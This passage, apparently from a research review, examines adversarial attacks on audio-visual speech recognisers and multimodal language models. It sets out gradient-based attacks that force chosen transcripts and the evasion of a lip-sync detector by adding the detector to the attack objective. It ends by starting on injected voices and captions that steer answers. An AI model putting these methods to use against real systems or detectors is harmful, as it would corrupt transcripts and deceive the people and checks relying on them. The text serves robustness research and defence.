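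An attacker could do more damage by trying many faces on the same recording and keeping the one that gives the worst transcript. Nachesa and colleagues report averages for groups of 50 or more faces, which don't show how much damage the worst face does to a given sentence. The much larger losses on GRID and RoomReader also don't show what an attacker could do to familiar footage, because the words and voices in those datasets were unfamiliar too. Nobody in these studies took a clip that a model transcribed well and changed only its camera angle, lighting or picture quality to make the transcript fail.

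None of the studies shows an attacker choosing which errors appear in the transcript. Even the long passages that Gemini and Llama-AVSR invented have no known link to anything an attacker could put in the picture. This kind of video could make captions unreliable or a recording harder to search, but it gives an attacker no way to make a specific change, such as replacing "million" with "billion".

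## Can small, optimised changes to picture and sound control the transcript?

Replacing a speaker's face can make a transcript worse, but the attacker can't choose which words go wrong. Optimised noise gives the attacker more control, because they can use the model's own calculations to find changes that favour a chosen output. In tests on short, formulaic sentences, researchers have made an audio-visual recogniser write a sentence they picked in advance. However, they altered the sound and the picture together, so the experiments don't show how much the picture contributed.

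### From one signed step to a chosen sentence

A model's loss $L$ measures how far its output is from the correct answer $y$. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise it. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, write this with a separate budget for each stream:

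$$\max_{\delta_a,\,\delta_v} L\big(F(x_a+\delta_a,\; x_v+\delta_v),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_a\|_\infty \le \epsilon_a, \;\; \|\delta_v\|_\infty \le \epsilon_v$$

Here $F$ is the model, $x_a$ and $x_v$ are the original sound and video, and $\delta_a$ and $\delta_v$ are the perturbations. The double bars stand for the largest change to any single sound sample or pixel. The attack changes only the video when $\epsilon_a$ is zero, and only the sound when $\epsilon_v$ is zero.

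The sound and video budgets need separate values because people notice changes in sound and in pictures at very different numerical sizes. *Push-Pull* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets the video budget a thousand times higher than the sound budget for this reason. Any claim that one stream is easier to attack than the other therefore depends partly on the budgets the researchers chose.

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. The gradient $\nabla_{x_v} L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker keeps only the direction and moves every pixel by the full budget:

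$$x_v^{\text{adv}} = x_v + \epsilon_v\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_v} L(x_a, x_v, y)\big)$$

The step for the sound has the same form, with $x_a$ and $\epsilon_a$. Both gradients come from the same loss, so the video gradient depends on the sound even when the attack changes only the video.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them and they all push the same way. If $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$, the loss rises by roughly

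$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon_v \sum_i |g_i|$$

The mouth crops from a six-second clip contain 150 × 96 × 96 pixels, or about 1.4 million. Suppose that changing any one pixel by one grey level out of 256 changes the loss by one millionth. Changing every pixel by two levels, each in the direction that raises the loss, would then raise it by about 2.8 and make the correct transcript about 16 times less probable. Random noise of the same size would typically change the loss by about 0.002, because most of its effects cancel out. A model can therefore tolerate ordinary video noise well and still be vulnerable to optimised changes this small.

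One large step is crude, since the gradient is accurate only close to the original clip. Stronger attacks take many small steps of size $\alpha$, recalculate the gradient after each one, and clip the result so that it stays within the budget. In Chen and colleagues' notation, step $m$ is

$$x_m = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(x_{m-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_{m-1}} L)\big)$$

If a pixel's original value is 120 and the budget is 4, clipping keeps it between 116 and 124 however many steps the attacker takes. Two common variants are projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point inside the budget, and the momentum-based iterative method (MIM), which carries over part of each earlier step to avoid getting stuck.

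All of these attacks are untargeted. To obtain a particular sentence, the attacker replaces the correct answer with the desired words $t_1, \dots, t_K$ and lowers the loss instead of raising it. For a recogniser that writes one fragment at a time, that loss is

$$L_{\text{target}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p\big(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1},\; x_a+\delta_a,\; x_v+\delta_v\big)$$

The whole sentence comes out right only if every term becomes small. If an attack had a 90% chance of getting each word right, independently of the others, it would produce an exact six-word sentence 53% of the time and an exact 20-word sentence 12% of the time. Success on short commands is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on a paragraph of a speech.

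### The first attacks on audio-visual recognisers

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Ma, Petridis and Pantic, 2019, revised 2021) applied these methods to two audio-visual recognisers, one that identified single words from LRW and one that transcribed GRID's six-word commands. The work is older than AV-HuBERT, Auto-AVSR and the other recognisers described earlier.

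On LRW, the recogniser identified 97.20% of the unaltered words correctly. A single signed step cut its accuracy to between 10% and 38%, depending on how large a change was allowed, and repeated steps cut it to about zero. Random guessing among 500 words would give 0.2%. The paper's text gives "7%" where its table gives 0.07%. The table is more likely to be right, since it fits the near-zero results for repeated steps.

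The GRID attack was targeted, and it counted as a success only if the recogniser wrote the chosen sentence exactly. It succeeded in 2% to 77% of cases, again depending on the budget. Even the lowest rate is far above chance, because there are 64,000 possible sentences. Two GRID sentences picked at random agree on only about one word in six, so a target picked at random would typically require the attack to change nearly the whole command. These results show real control over the transcript, but only among sentences that follow GRID's fixed pattern, because a recogniser trained on GRID has learned to write no others.

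Both results come from perturbing the sound and the video together, so neither can be attributed to the video. Changing the sound can be enough on its own. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) made a sound-only recogniser write any full sentence they chose, with a success rate of 100%. They hid the changes under louder parts of the recording, where people can't hear them, and confirmed this with human listeners. In the joint attack on GRID, the perturbed video might have contributed substantially or not at all. An attack with the same limit on changes to the sound, but with untouched video, would have shown how much the video added.

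More recent recognisers can still be attacked through the sound. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) reports that targeted attacks on Whisper succeeded on 50% to 90% of sentences with very little added noise. Whisper coped much better with random noise than a comparison model trained on audiobooks, but did about as badly under an untargeted attack when the two models were of similar size. Whisper-Flamingo and Llama-AVSR build on Whisper and may well have the same weakness, although these attacks don't test either system.

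### A detector based on lip synchronisation

Ma, Petridis and Pantic proposed a defence based on the normal correlation between sound and video. They assumed that adversarial noise weakens this correlation, even when a viewer can't see or hear anything wrong. They measured the correlation with SyncNet, a network that checks lip synchronisation.

SyncNet has one branch for sound and one for video. Each turns a fifth of a second of its input into a list of features, and training brings the two lists close together when the sound and the mouth belong to the same moment and pushes them apart when they don't. To score a clip, the program shifts the sound backwards and forwards against the video and calculates the distance $d_k$ between the features at each shift $k$. The synchrony score is

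$$\text{score} = \mathrm{median}_k\, d_k - \min_k d_k$$

The score is high when one shift fits much better than the rest, as in a genuine clip, and low when no shift stands out. Adversarial noise can lower the score without delaying the lips, by disturbing the features in both branches so that even the correct alignment fits poorly. The detector flags any clip whose score falls below a threshold.

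On LRW, the detector's area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.77 and 0.99. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked clip as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detection was less reliable for subtler attacks.

An AUC of 0.77, the lower end of that range, is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the scores of clean and attacked clips follow bell curves of equal width, and an operator accepts false alarms on 5% of clean clips. The detector would then catch about 95% of attacks at an AUC of 0.99, but only about 27% at 0.77. An attacker who only wants LRW words to come out wrong could probably use subtle changes, given how completely the repeated steps succeeded. On GRID the success rate varied widely with the budget, so an attacker who wants a particular sentence may have to choose between producing it reliably and avoiding detection.

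A related measurement supports the premise behind the detector. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used four attack methods of increasing strength against a model that recognises events in video clips. The stronger the attack, the less similar the model's sound and picture features became. The researchers measured this similarity inside the attacked model, not with an independent network such as SyncNet.

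The detector's weakness is that it is itself a neural network with a gradient. An attacker who knows about it can add it to the objective and look for a perturbation that changes the transcript while keeping the synchrony score high. In general form, with a weight $\lambda$ on the second goal, the attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{target}} - \lambda \cdot \text{score}$$

*DARE* (Mishra, Gupta and Gupta, 2021, *Knowledge-Based Systems*) takes this approach in direct response to the synchrony defence, deceiving the recogniser and the detector at once. The detection rates on LRW therefore describe an attacker who didn't try to avoid detection. Fewer perturbations within the same size limit will deceive both systems, so the detector may still make an attack harder even if it can't stop it.

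### Noise on the lips alone

FATALRead, which appeared in *Applied Intelligence* in 2022 and shares two authors with DARE, attacks lip-reading models that identify single words from the silent video in LRW. The attack succeeded against the leading lip-reading models of the time, despite two features of the task that might have protected them: the mouth occupies a small area, which leaves fewer useful pixels than in most video classification, and the models combine information from many frames. It also got past well-known defences that transform the video before the model processes it.

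FATALRead worked better when its loss used the model's raw scores, called logits, instead of the probabilities calculated from them. The reason is that probabilities flatten out when a model is confident. If $p_y$ is the probability of the correct word and $z_y$ is its logit, then

$$\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial z_y} = p_y(1-p_y)$$

At $p_y = 0.999$ this gradient is about 0.001, so the attacker has hardly any signal to follow. The logit does not flatten out in this way. High confidence in a word can therefore defeat a badly designed attack without protecting the model against a better one.

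FATALRead shows that small changes to pixels can corrupt the features a network extracts from the lips. The attacked network used only video, so the result doesn't show whether the same corrupted features would override clean audio in an audio-visual recogniser.

### Event recognition: one stream at a time

Tian and Xu did attack the sound and the picture separately, as well as together, but on a different task. Their models name the event in a clip, such as someone playing the cello or chopping wood, from six seconds of sound and a single video frame. Tian and Xu compared the results with those of models that used only one stream. The table gives accuracy in per cent under MIM, the strongest of their three attacks, on a set of music clips with 11 instruments and on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of YouTube clips with 27 kinds of action.

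| Model and input | Music clips | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Audio-visual, both streams clean | 88.5 | 72.4 |
| Sound-only model, clean | 59.6 | 36.0 |
| Picture-only model, clean | 81.7 | 66.1 |
| Audio-visual, sound attacked | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Audio-visual, picture attacked | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Audio-visual, both attacked | 0.0 | 0.3 |

When only the picture was attacked, the clean sound hardly protected the audio-visual model, which almost never named the right event. A model that used the sound alone was right for 60% of the music clips.

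The row where the sound was attacked is more relevant to transcription, because sound is the weaker stream in event recognition, as the picture is in speech recognition. On Kinetics-Sounds, sound alone identified only 36% of events and the clean picture alone identified 66%, yet perturbing the sound reduced the whole model's accuracy to 3.9%. A stream that is a poor guide to the right answer can therefore still force a wrong one. By analogy, the small contribution of lips to a clean transcript doesn't guarantee that perturbing them would do little harm.

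This can happen because Tian and Xu's main model, like Peng and colleagues' classifier, adds up the scores that the two streams give to each possible answer. If the clean sound puts "cello" 5 points ahead of "guitar" but the perturbed picture puts "guitar" 8 points ahead, "guitar" wins by 3. Adding the scores doesn't limit the picture's contribution or test whether it is plausible. The weaker stream rarely produces such extreme values in ordinary clips, but an attack searches for inputs that make it do so.

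The exact size of the effect is less certain. In the paper's tests of defences, MIM reduced the same undefended model's accuracy on music clips to 20.2% when the sound was attacked and 16.4% when the picture was attacked, well above the figures in the main results. A different attack budget would account for the difference, but the paper doesn't explain it. In both sets of results, the attacked audio-visual model did much worse than a model that used only the clean stream.

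Tian and Xu also used the one-step attack to compare five ways of fusing the streams on the music clips. When they attacked both streams, the two methods that kept the sound and picture features side by side retained 15.4% and 13.5% accuracy, while the three that blended them retained between 3.8% and 4.8%. Tian and Xu infer that more interaction between the streams may make a model easier to attack, but the gap amounts to only about ten of the 104 test clips. When they attacked the picture alone, accuracy was between 39% and 45% for all five methods, so the choice of fusion made little difference.

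### A defence for event recognition

Tian and Xu's own defence has two parts. The first changes the training loss by adding the cosine similarity between the sound and picture features:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{f_a \cdot f_v}{\|f_a\|\,\|f_v\|}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second pushes the two kinds of features apart, which also made the features of each class more compact within each stream, so an attack must change them more to reach another class. The second part of the defence is a memory of clean features from the training data. The model approximates each new clip's features as a mixture of a few stored ones, then averages the result with the original features. This should partly remove noise that doesn't resemble anything in the memory.

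The next table gives accuracy in per cent under MIM, with the clean single-stream model for comparison.

| Stream attacked | Music, no defence | Music, defended | Music, clean stream alone | Kinetics, no defence | Kinetics, defended | Kinetics, clean stream alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 90.4 | – | 72.4 | 71.3 | – |
| Sound | 20.2 | 64.4 | 81.7 | 11.2 | 44.7 | 66.1 |
| Picture | 16.4 | 27.9 | 59.6 | 9.6 | 16.0 | 36.0 |
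| Both | 0.0 | 18.3 | – | 0.3 | 10.0 | – |

The defence barely reduced performance on clean clips. It helped a good deal against attacks on the sound but much less against attacks on the picture. On both datasets, the defended model still did less than half as well as one that ignored the picture. The paper doesn't state whether the attacker calculated gradients through the memory step, and an attacker who did so might do better.

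In the same experiments, one defence resisted attacks on the sound by largely ignoring the sound. PCL, a method designed for image classifiers, kept 63.0% accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds when Tian and Xu attacked the sound, but it reached only 64.5% on clean clips, below the 66.1% of the picture-only model. Tian and Xu therefore devised a measure that adds clean accuracy to the average accuracy under attack and subtracts the same total for the undefended model. The measure penalises such shortcuts, but a defence that uses one can still score well. Under MIM on Kinetics-Sounds, PCL scored 19.4 and their own defence 15.5. A speech recogniser could likewise pass a test of manipulated video by largely ignoring the lips, but it would lose the help they provide in noise.

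### Finding out who is speaking

*Push-Pull* examines active speaker detection, a task closer to speech recognition. The task is to determine, for each video frame, whether the person on screen is the one talking. Chen and colleagues attacked TalkNet, a model that compares a cropped face with the soundtrack, on 450 clips it had classified correctly. Its mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks speaking frames above non-speaking ones, was therefore 100% before the attack. With PGD at one budget setting, this fell to 99% when they perturbed only the sound, 77% with only the video, and 65.2% with both.

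On this task, perturbing the video is thus more effective than perturbing the sound, and perturbing both is more effective still. Chen and colleagues suggest that video has the larger effect because a clip contains far more pixels than sound samples. The task probably matters too, because a soundtrack can show that somebody is talking but not whether it is the person in the picture, so the model has to rely on the face. The sound budget was also a thousandth of the video budget, and the paper gives no common scale for comparing how audible and how visible the changes were.

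Five volunteers could hardly tell the attacked clips from the originals. When asked which of two clips matched a reference, they were right 53.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The test used only 12 pairs, so people might notice the noise somewhat more often than this.

The attack needed access to the model. Chen and colleagues' perturbations had almost no effect on TalkNet when they were calculated on a slightly different version of it, either without the cross-attention layer or with spectrograms as sound features. Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations transferred better between event-recognition models. Those from a one-step attack succeeded on up to 78.3% of clips against the model they were made for, and on an average of 31.7% against seven others. Hiding random stretches of the clip while calculating the gradient improved transfer further. All seven models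 used the same few types of encoder and the same training data, so a closed commercial recogniser would probably be a harder target.

Chen and colleagues' defence adds four terms to the training loss, which push speech and non-speech features apart and pull features within each class together, whether they come from sound or picture. With the best pair of terms, the model had a mean average precision of 93.2% under PGD, on a different selection of clips from the one above. The undefended model scored 47.8%, and the best version with adversarial training, which adds attacked clips to the training data, scored 60.0%. Combining the new terms with adversarial training raised the score to nearly 100%.

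Results this high should be tested harder than they are in the paper. Two of the terms gave 81% and 74% separately but only 49% together, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that tighter, better separated classes make a model safer. Some versions of the training may leave the model with gradients that mislead the attacker without making its decisions more stable. Perturbations made on another model could reveal this, but Chen and colleagues tried those only against the undefended TalkNet.

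The defence also makes sound and picture features more alike, whereas Tian and Xu's makes them less alike. Tian and Xu tried making them more alike, but it worked less well. The tasks may explain the disagreement, since active speaker detection depends on whether voice and face agree, while in event recognition each stream can supply evidence that the other lacks. Transcription needs some agreement to pick out the right speaker and some independent evidence to tell "million" from "billion". Neither result shows which approach would suit transcription.

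An attack on active speaker detection could also affect a transcript indirectly. If a meeting system uses a detector to choose whose face to pass to the recogniser, perturbed video could make the detector choose the wrong face. The recogniser would then receive genuine lip movements that don't match the voice. *Push-Pull* mentions the general risk of errors spreading to later stages but doesn't measure it.

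### From labels to sentences

Event recognition and active speaker detection both end in a choice among a few labels, whereas a transcript is a long sequence. This makes a transcript easier to spoil, because an attacker needs to change only a few words and an early error can lead the decoder into more. Dictating the transcript is harder, because the attacker has to override clean sound at every word while the words already written bias the decoder towards a plausible sentence. The results on labels therefore make it plausible that perturbed video could damage a transcript, but they are much weaker evidence that it could determine one.

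False lip movements can't turn "pat" into "bat", because "p" and "b" look the same on the lips, but optimised noise might. The noise only has to change the network's internal features, and doesn't have to look like any mouth shape. It could produce "bat" only if some visual features, however unnatural, make the decoder more likely to output "b" than "p". Training on genuine lip movements does little to encourage such features, but doesn't rule them out.

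Optimised noise can also push the video's probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than real lip movements do. In the earlier example with invented numbers, where the voice says "ba", clear "ga" lips gave "ba" a probability of 0.01, so "ga" outscored "ba" whenever the sound had less than about 51% of the weight. If a perturbation lowered the video's probability for "ba" to one in a million and raised that for "ga" to 0.98, "ga" would win unless the sound had more than 78% of the weight. A fixed weighting that protects against false lip movements may therefore still fail against optimised noise.

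Video processing could weaken such an attack, because a perturbation calculated for the final mouth crop has to survive face detection, cropping, resizing and, on a video call, compression. FATALRead succeeded against defences that transform the video, which suggests that this processing wouldn't reliably stop an attack, but that evidence comes from lip-reading single words.

Searches in December 2026 found no published attack that optimises only the video input to a transformer-based or language-model-based speech recogniser. Wen and colleagues' survey of audio-visual attacks doesn't include one either. The speech recognition attacks it describes perturb sound, and its one joint attack on sound and picture targets event recognition. It also lists a backdoor tried on AVSR, but that requires tampering with training rather than altering a clip. The direct evidence on perturbed video in audio-visual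 transcription still comes from the older LRW and GRID models, where the sound changed too.

Recent work still concentrates on sound. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) tests whether an attack still produces a chosen sentence after the audio is played through a portable speaker and recorded on a laptop, and counts only exact transcripts as successes. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, note that attacks that add noise directly to the recording often transfer poorly to closed systems, and propose altering features of the speech before resynthesising it. For general audio-visual language models, *SoundBreak* (2026) reports that untargeted attacks through sound alone succeed up to 96% of the time.

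This emphasis makes sense for an attacker who can edit the whole file, since changes to the sound alone can produce a transcript the attacker chose. A video-only attack matters when the attacker can alter the picture but not the sound, for instance through a compromised camera or a filter that processes only video.

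## How do general audio-visual language models settle conflicts, and can one channel steer them?

An audio-visual language model is a general language model that also accepts sound and video. People ask these models what is happening in a clip more often than they ask for an exact transcript. When sound and picture disagree, the models usually follow the picture, whereas dedicated speech recognisers tend to follow the sound. An attacker can push several of these language models towards a chosen answer by adding speech to the soundtrack or text to the frames.

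### Whole frames instead of mouth crops

General audio-visual language models usually have a design like Llama-AVSR's, in which a language model processes both sound and video tokens, but their video input is different. Auto-AVSR receives 150 close-ups of the mouth from a six-second clip. *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* (Sudheer, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested VideoLLaMA 2, a 2024 model, with only 16 whole frames per clip.

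Over six seconds, that is one frame every 0.375 seconds. If the lips close for a tenth of a second to say "p", the chance that any frame shows them closed is only about one in four, and the mouth may fill only a small part of that frame. A model with this input can therefore hardly read lips. It can still read text on the screen, because a few whole frames can clearly show a caption, just as they can show a kitchen or a dog.

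Training also favours the picture. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* points out that developers often add sound to a model that already handles images and text, or train on examples that are mostly about the picture.

### Silent, swapped and shifted soundtracks

Clips with no sound give the clearest evidence that these models guess sounds from the picture. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, used videos of falls, crashes and other accidents, where the picture suggests a particular noise. They silenced the soundtrack, replaced it with one from another video, or moved it earlier or later. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the original and altered clips.

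| Model | Year | Sound present: original | Sound present: silenced | Sound fits: original | Sound fits: swapped | Timing: original | Timing: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 100.0 | 13.4 | 93.6 | 18.3 | 54.9 | 46.5 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 2026 | 100.0 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 4.9 | 83.8 | 13.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 2026 | 66.2 | 4.2 | 88.7 | 19.9 | 35.9 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2025 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 37.3 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
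| Ming-flash-omni 2.0 | 2026 | 95.7 | 54.9 | 90.1 | 15.5 | 54.2 | 20.1 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 2026 | 99.3 | 2.1 | 89.4 | 15.3 | 73.9 | 9.9 |

Five of the six models described nonexistent sounds in more than 80% of the silenced clips. GPT-5.5 (2026) received only the frames through its interface but still wrote that an impact sound lined up with a man's fall.

A model can score well on the original clips by giving a default answer. Qwen3-Omni judged the timing correctly in every original clip but only 1.4% of the shifted ones, because it called nearly everything synchronised. The results for swapped sound are harder to interpret because the models were told to describe what they saw and heard, not to judge whether the two matched. Some low scores may come from models that heard the new sound but didn't comment on the mismatch. The silenced clips don't have this problem, because any sound a model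 described was invented.

Wen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-Omni to prefer answers that matched the actual soundtrack, which raised its average score on the three tests by 28 percentage points. Training on shifted sound alone barely helped with silenced or swapped sound. The model seems to need separate training to check whether a sound is present, what it is and when it occurs.

### Where the picture overrides the sound

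A model might ignore a sound because its audio encoder failed to recognise it, or because the language model dropped the information later. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* separates these possibilities, mainly in a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni (2025). The study used 500 clips, half with their own soundtrack and half with one from elsewhere. Most of the sounds were not speech. Another language model scored how faithfully Qwen's descriptions matched what was audible, and the score was 60% for matching clips and 23% for mismatched ones.

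The researchers then converted the model's internal features at each audio token into the nearest word in its vocabulary. In the last five layers, words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard" appeared, often in both English and Chinese. These words scored 61.4% for capturing the true sounds, even in clips where the written description left them out. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the second counts whether the right sounds appear among the decoded words, while a description can give only one account. Still, the audio encoder had evidently recognised many of the sounds that the description omitted.

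To find where the information was lost, the researchers blocked parts of the model's attention. In each layer, attention computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

where $Q$ and $K$ determine how strongly each position draws on every other position, $V$ holds the information it draws, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The mask $M$ is normally zero for positions that the model may use. Setting an entry to $-\infty$ makes that weight zero, so the words being written can no longer draw on, for example, the video tokens. The researchers did this for nine layers at a time.

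When the model was asked what it could hear in mismatched clips, blocking the sound in the final layers lowered its score by up to 50% in relative terms, while blocking the video there raised it by about 50%. The video had therefore been reducing the sound's influence on the answer. In matching clips, blocking the sound lowered the score by only about 10% because the model could guess the sound from the picture, so tests on ordinary videos can't show whether a model uses the sound.

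The paper suggests that this bias comes from training mostly on images and text. It compared the model word by word with Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that receives no sound. About 85% of the sound-related words that the audio-visual model wrote were among the picture-only model's top three choices. This figure probably overstates the similarity, because half of the clips had matching sound, which can often be guessed from the picture alone. The picture-only model also received the words already written, which made the next one easier to guess.

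Sudheer and colleagues also found that VideoLLaMA 2's answers to conflicting clips settled late, at around layer 25 of 28. Switching off certain attention heads in layers 15 to 18 made its answers worse, so they infer that the model detects the conflict and then overrides it. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and most answers would settle near the end of a network anyway.

Their evidence from another model, InternVideo2 (2024), is weaker. Its accuracy fell from 60.1% on a full set of questions to 27.8% on conflicting clips, which they interpret as a sign that the conflict misled the model. But the right answer was "no" for 92% of those clips, so a model that answered "yes" three quarters of the time, whatever the input, would have scored 29%.

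### A recording of a dog, or a voice saying there is a dog

A sound can be direct evidence of a dog, such as barking, or a statement, such as a voice saying that there is a dog. Similarly, a picture can show a dog or the words "there is a dog". Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-PvP*, tested the two forms separately, using 2,000 sets of three conflicting labels. For example, the image might indicate a cat, the sound a dog and the written text a horse. They made four versions of each set, with the image and the sound each appearing as direct evidence or as a statement, for a total of 8,000 samples. The questions were open-ended and didn't mention seeing or hearing.

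The five models were Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3 Flash, all from 2025, and MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Gemma 4 E4B, both from 2026. A bias toward the image was the most common in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and version. A bias toward the sound was the least common in 18, usually accounting for under 10% of answers.

These results come from prompts that always put the image first, and the order of the inputs mattered a great deal. When the image and sound were both statements, Gemma 4 followed the image in 75.9% of answers if it came first, 17.4% if it came second and 46.1% if it came third. Qwen2.5-Omni generally favoured whatever came last. The next table averages over all six orders for these two models and shows the percentage of answers that followed each input alone, or that pointed out the conflict or reported all three inputs without choosing.

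| Model | Image | Sound | Followed image | Followed sound | Followed text | Noted conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Photograph | Recording | 56.2 | 3.2 | 24.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Photograph | Spoken statement | 50.0 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Written statement | Recording | 33.0 | 4.3 | 21.5 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Written statement | Spoken statement | 24.0 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 55.7 |
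| Gemma 4 E4B | Photograph | Recording | 63.1 | 0.9 | 22.9 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Photograph | Spoken statement | 57.3 | 14.5 | 16.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Written statement | Recording | 53.4 | 0.7 | 33.5 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Written statement | Spoken statement | 46.5 | 12.0 | 24.7 | 7.6 |

Even after averaging, both models followed the image more often than the sound or the text in every version. When the image was a written statement, putting it first had made this preference look stronger than it was in Gemma 4 and weaker than it was in Qwen2.5-Omni. When the sound was also a statement, averaging lowered the share following the image from 74.9% to 46.5% for Gemma 4 and raised it from 12.7% to 24.0% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Photographs influenced both models more than written statements did, but spoken statements influenced them more than recordings did. Piao and colleagues suggest that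 this comes from how the encoders were trained. Image encoders learn to recognise what a picture shows, while many audio encoders come from speech recognition, where the words matter and other sounds, such as a barking dog, are background noise. This hypothesis would help explain why a general model can transcribe speech well and still give little weight to other sounds.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict, from the model's internal features, which input its answer would follow. Most did better than chance within the first two layers. This is consistent with the evidence that the picture overrides the sound later, because early features can carry clues about which input the answer is likely to follow, such as the type of image or the subject of the question, before the model has settled on an answer.

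A change in how the model chooses its words reduced the image bias in Gemma 4 without retraining. At each step, the researchers calculated one set of word scores from the sound and question alone, $z_{\text{sound}}$, and another from the full input, $z_{\text{full}}$. They then combined them:

$$z = 1.5\,z_{\text{sound}} - 0.5\,z_{\text{full}}$$

Suppose that "dog" scores 2 from the sound alone and 0 from the full input, while "cat", the animal in the picture, scores 1 and 4. "Cat" wins on the full input, but "dog" wins under the new scores, which are 3 for "dog" and −0.5 for "cat". With written and spoken statements, the change cut the share of answers following the image from 74.9% to 38.8%, but Gemma 4 still rarely followed the sound. Most of the drop was offset by an increase in answers that noted the conflict, from 7.2% to 38.6%.

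Spoken statements also had a strong effect in *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models, from PandaGPT (2023) to Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), on more than 3,300 questions. In its hardest type of conflict, a video shows what caused an event while a voice confidently names a different cause. The voice often misled the models, although the paper gives their average accuracy as 33% in one place and 5.5% in another. So these models don't always favour the picture, and may follow a spoken explanation even if they would have ignored a conflicting noise.

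### Speech that doesn't fit the scene

Audio-visual language models favour the picture and speech recognisers favour the sound, but the two findings come from different tasks. In *SVHalluc* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), one model performed both tasks. The study tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,405 questions about narrated cooking videos. In one task, the clip had either its own narration or narration from another video, and the model had to decide whether the speech described what was on screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 93.1% of the time, Qwen2.5-Omni 77.7%, and the newer Qwen3-Omni 55.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen3-Omni answered "yes" for every matching clip, and its scores imply that it also did so for about nine in ten of the mismatched ones.

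However, when Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-Omni what the person in each clip said, its transcripts had a word error rate (WER) of only 9.15%, measured against Whisper's transcripts. Because Whisper also makes mistakes, this figure measures how closely the two systems agreed rather than how accurate either was. Even so, Qwen3-Omni could clearly recognize the words but failed to compare them with the scene.

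This suggests that the two biases arise from different tasks. Sound is the better guide to what someone said, but the picture is usually the better guide to what is happening. In Tian and Xu's tests of event recognition, for instance, far more actions were identified from the picture alone than from the sound alone. If training strengthens whichever stream reduces errors fastest, as Peng and colleagues found in simple classifiers, a speech recogniser would come to rely on sound and a scene model on the picture.

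Qwen2.5-Omni gave picture-based answers even when asked what it could hear, so the instruction alone doesn't determine whether a model follows the sound or the picture. Its test used mostly non-speech sounds, so the type of sound probably matters as well. Cooking videos often show the food instead of the speaker's mouth, so the results from them don't show how false lip movements would affect a model. A more direct test would use clips in which the lips clearly contradict the voice, and ask the same model to transcribe some and describe others.

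Speech can also change a model's answers about what is visible. On questions about whether an object mentioned by the narrator was visible, Qwen3-Omni was right 79.5% of the time with sound and 84.9% without it. Harder questions were about whether an event was visible, where the event combined an action from the speech with an object from the picture, or the reverse. On these, its accuracy was 74.3% with sound and 87.1% without it.

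The second result is less convincing than it looks. With sound alone, the model scored 80.3%, higher than with sound and picture together, although the paper's text describes this as a drop. A model can't see an event without a picture, so the wording of the questions must have given away some of the answers. The object test doesn't have this flaw, since the model scored only 49.3% on it without the picture.

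Questions about timing were harder still. The five open models did little or no better than guessing (50%) when asked whether an action took place while the narrator was describing it. They scored between 50% and 51.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.2%. In another task, the models had to pick the action on screen while the narrator described a different one. Adding a written transcript to the input reduced Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on this task from 61.8% to 49.7%, so the same distracting words had more influence as text than as speech.

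### Steering answers with a voice or a caption

The conflicts above show which input a model tends to follow, and an attacker could use that tendency to obtain a particular wrong answer. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) mixed a synthetic voice into the soundtrack, wrote text over the frames, or did both. Their attacks need no access to the model. For each question, they picked a wrong answer at random and counted an attack as successful only if the model gave that answer.

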